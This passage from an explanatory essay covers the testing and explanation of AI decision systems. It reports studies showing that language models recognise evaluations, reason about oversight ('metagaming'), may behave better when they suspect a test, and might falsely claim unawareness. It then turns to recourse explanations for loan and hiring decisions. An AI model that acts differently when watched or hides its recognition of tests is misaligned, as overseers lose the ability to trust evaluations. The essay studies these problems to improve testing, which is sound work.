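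Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for their share of all conversations. Suppose all of these failures occur in conversations about one subject, which makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would include only about 1,000 on that subject. If the developer replays 100,000 conversations on the subject, about 10 should fail, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying this by the subject's share of 1 in 1,000 gives an overall rate of 1 in 10 million.

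This works only if the developer knows which subject is risky and has enough past conversations about it. In this example, the developer would need records of about 100 million conversations to find 100,000 on the subject. If the failure depends on something only the new model can do, old conversations may never trigger it. Developers can invent cases to fill these gaps, but a language model may recognise an invented case as a test.

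### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that an input is a test and not real use. A credit model that reads only income and debt gives the same score whether the applicant is real or invented. A language model, however, gets clues that an input is a test from its wording, the kind of task and details that seem too convenient. If the model behaves better when it sees these clues, tests will make it look safer than it is.

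There is some evidence that results from test inputs can fail to hold in use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites tests for covert misbehaviour in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned explicitly about being tested. Removing that reasoning could make them misbehave more.

OpenAI's 2026 study of replayed conversations compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in ordinary tests, replayed conversations and real ones. The tests ranged from maths exams and coding tasks to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive its overseers. The study used three measures of evaluation awareness. For the first, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each full conversation and classified it as a test or real use. The other two were whether the model's reasoning included statements that it was being tested, and whether it included "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

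| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that it is a test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The ordinary tests were often easy to spot because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file named "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

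Better simulation can remove clues that a session isn't real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute used the coding agent Claude Code, then had models attempt those tasks in a simulated version of the software. When shown a real session and a simulated one side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

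The models could still recognise the most important tests, which gave them opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. A model asked to weaken its successor's defences might suspect a test even in real use. Its behaviour in the test could still be representative if real tasks of the same kind arouse the same suspicion. This is a good defence of realistic tests, but nobody can check whether it holds for tasks that models have not yet received in real use.

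Models can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and on real prompts, except in one test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that not mentioning a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it.

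### What similar detection rates show

OpenAI's result is good evidence that replay removes the obvious clues, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 cannot tell replayed conversations from real ones. With a factor of 2.6, it could still classify as many as 14% of replayed conversations as tests. Even a model that flags both kinds at the same rate, say 5%, might still correctly pick the replay when shown one of each side by side.

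The comparison was also easier than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier replies and not those of an older model.

An older model's replies can affect how test-like a conversation seems. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had six models judge how test-like real coding conversations with each of the six seemed. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in these judgments. Every judge found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. When the judges replaced up to nine of the final messages with their own, the original model still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation.

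The effect seems to come mainly from differences in style rather than from the judges detecting that someone else had written the replies. They rated conversations from their own model family as only slightly less test-like than the others, at 0.50 compared with 0.52. The effect could still bias a replay test if the old model's style makes ordinary conversations look more like tests to the new model.

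Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test conversations from 333 real ones. They asked each model up to five questions about every conversation, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so the problem may be getting worse.

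These scores measure a model's ability to recognize tests when asked. They do not measure how often it suspects a test unprompted, or whether it acts on that suspicion. Li and colleagues treat the result of direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could give false answers to appear unaware, and they did not test for this.

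A more direct check is to change the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal activity linked to this recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack for the leading commercial models. None of these studies examined loan decisions, but a pair of invented loan applications that differ only in the applicants' names might well look like a test for racial bias.

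### Applicants who act on the explanation

An explanation can become false because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company whose model screens applicants for programming jobs. The model favours people with a master's degree and people who often publish code on GitHub. A rejected applicant can earn the degree, which teaches programming skills, or use a tool that posts trivial changes to GitHub every day. If many applicants use the tool, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model may ignore it.

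If many refused loan applicants borrowed from relatives to pay off their bank debts, a low recorded debt would become a weaker sign that someone will repay. A refitted model might then give debt less weight and refuse some of the people who had followed the advice to reduce their debt.

König and colleagues simulated this with college admissions data. Their model predicted students' first-year grades from one feature that influenced the grades and another that only reflected the grades' underlying causes. Rejected applicants followed the advice, and the researchers refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data. Acceptance among those applicants fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactual explanations or from causal recourse, Karimi and colleagues' method of searching for minimal actions. It did not fall when the advice concerned only the feature that influenced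 grades.

The simulation shows how badly advice can fail, but it does not measure how often advice fails in practice. The researchers deliberately made the less useful feature easier to change, and every rejected applicant in the simulation followed the advice. Some real applicants would ignore it or fail to carry it out.

Their recommendation is to advise only changes that make a person better qualified. For a bank, this means changes that make repayment more likely, so the bank has to know what causes people to repay. Even then, the advice can fail, as another example from the paper shows:

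- Half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree.
- Among those without a degree, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified. The model rejects the inactive 55%, who are the least able to work independently.
- The rejected applicants all get degrees. This helps some of them, but only 18% become qualified.
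- The company refits the model on data in which a fifth of the records come from these applicants. Only 43% of the people with degrees are now qualified, so the new model rejects them all.

The degree really did improve people's skills. It became a worse sign of skill because of who was getting it.

Applicants can also follow a true explanation and be refused again, even if the system never changes. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made under fixed rules for computer access and US public benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would still be refused because of the home.

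When several reasons applied, the share of explanations that named enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision ranged from 23% to 99% across models. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached 92% to 99%, but averaged 84% when there were at least four independent reasons. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%.

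Even these figures rest on a lenient standard, because an explanation counts as a success if it names the right facts, even if it doesn't include how to change them. Arunkumar V also had 13 models write to the applicant, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked in only 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model.

Checking that the stated reasons are true would not catch this problem. When GPT-6 Luna rated whether explanations were correct, its ratings poorly predicted whether they could lead to an approval (0.62, where 0.5 is chance). Its ratings of whether acting on the explanations would work scored 0.97. Instead of using a judge like GPT-6 Luna, a bank can rerun its own model with the proposed changes.

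### Whether to promise a reversal

Some philosophers think counterfactual explanations should not aim to advise people on reversing a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. Two counterfactuals are true. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Only the second gives the applicant something to act on, but it hides the main reason for the refusal.

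It also makes the applicant seem responsible for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building burns because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had replaced their furniture with fountains. They also object, as Barocas and colleagues had, that such advice rests on hidden assumptions about what people can change.

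The case for giving advice is that people need to plan their lives. If they know what would change a decision, they can work towards that change, which they can't do if they learn only that their age counted against them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that advice has value but think explanations should first help people understand the decision. The two aims conflict less if the bank gives both counterfactuals. The bank could also make its advice more dependable by agreeing to judge returning applicants by the old model for a year.

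Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between changing a future decision and getting a past one revoked. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence that something went wrong, and Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model. The 65-year-old could enter an age of 55 and find out what the bank's advice had left out.

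Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model's owner can build it so that its counterfactual explanations look fair to an auditor when they are not.
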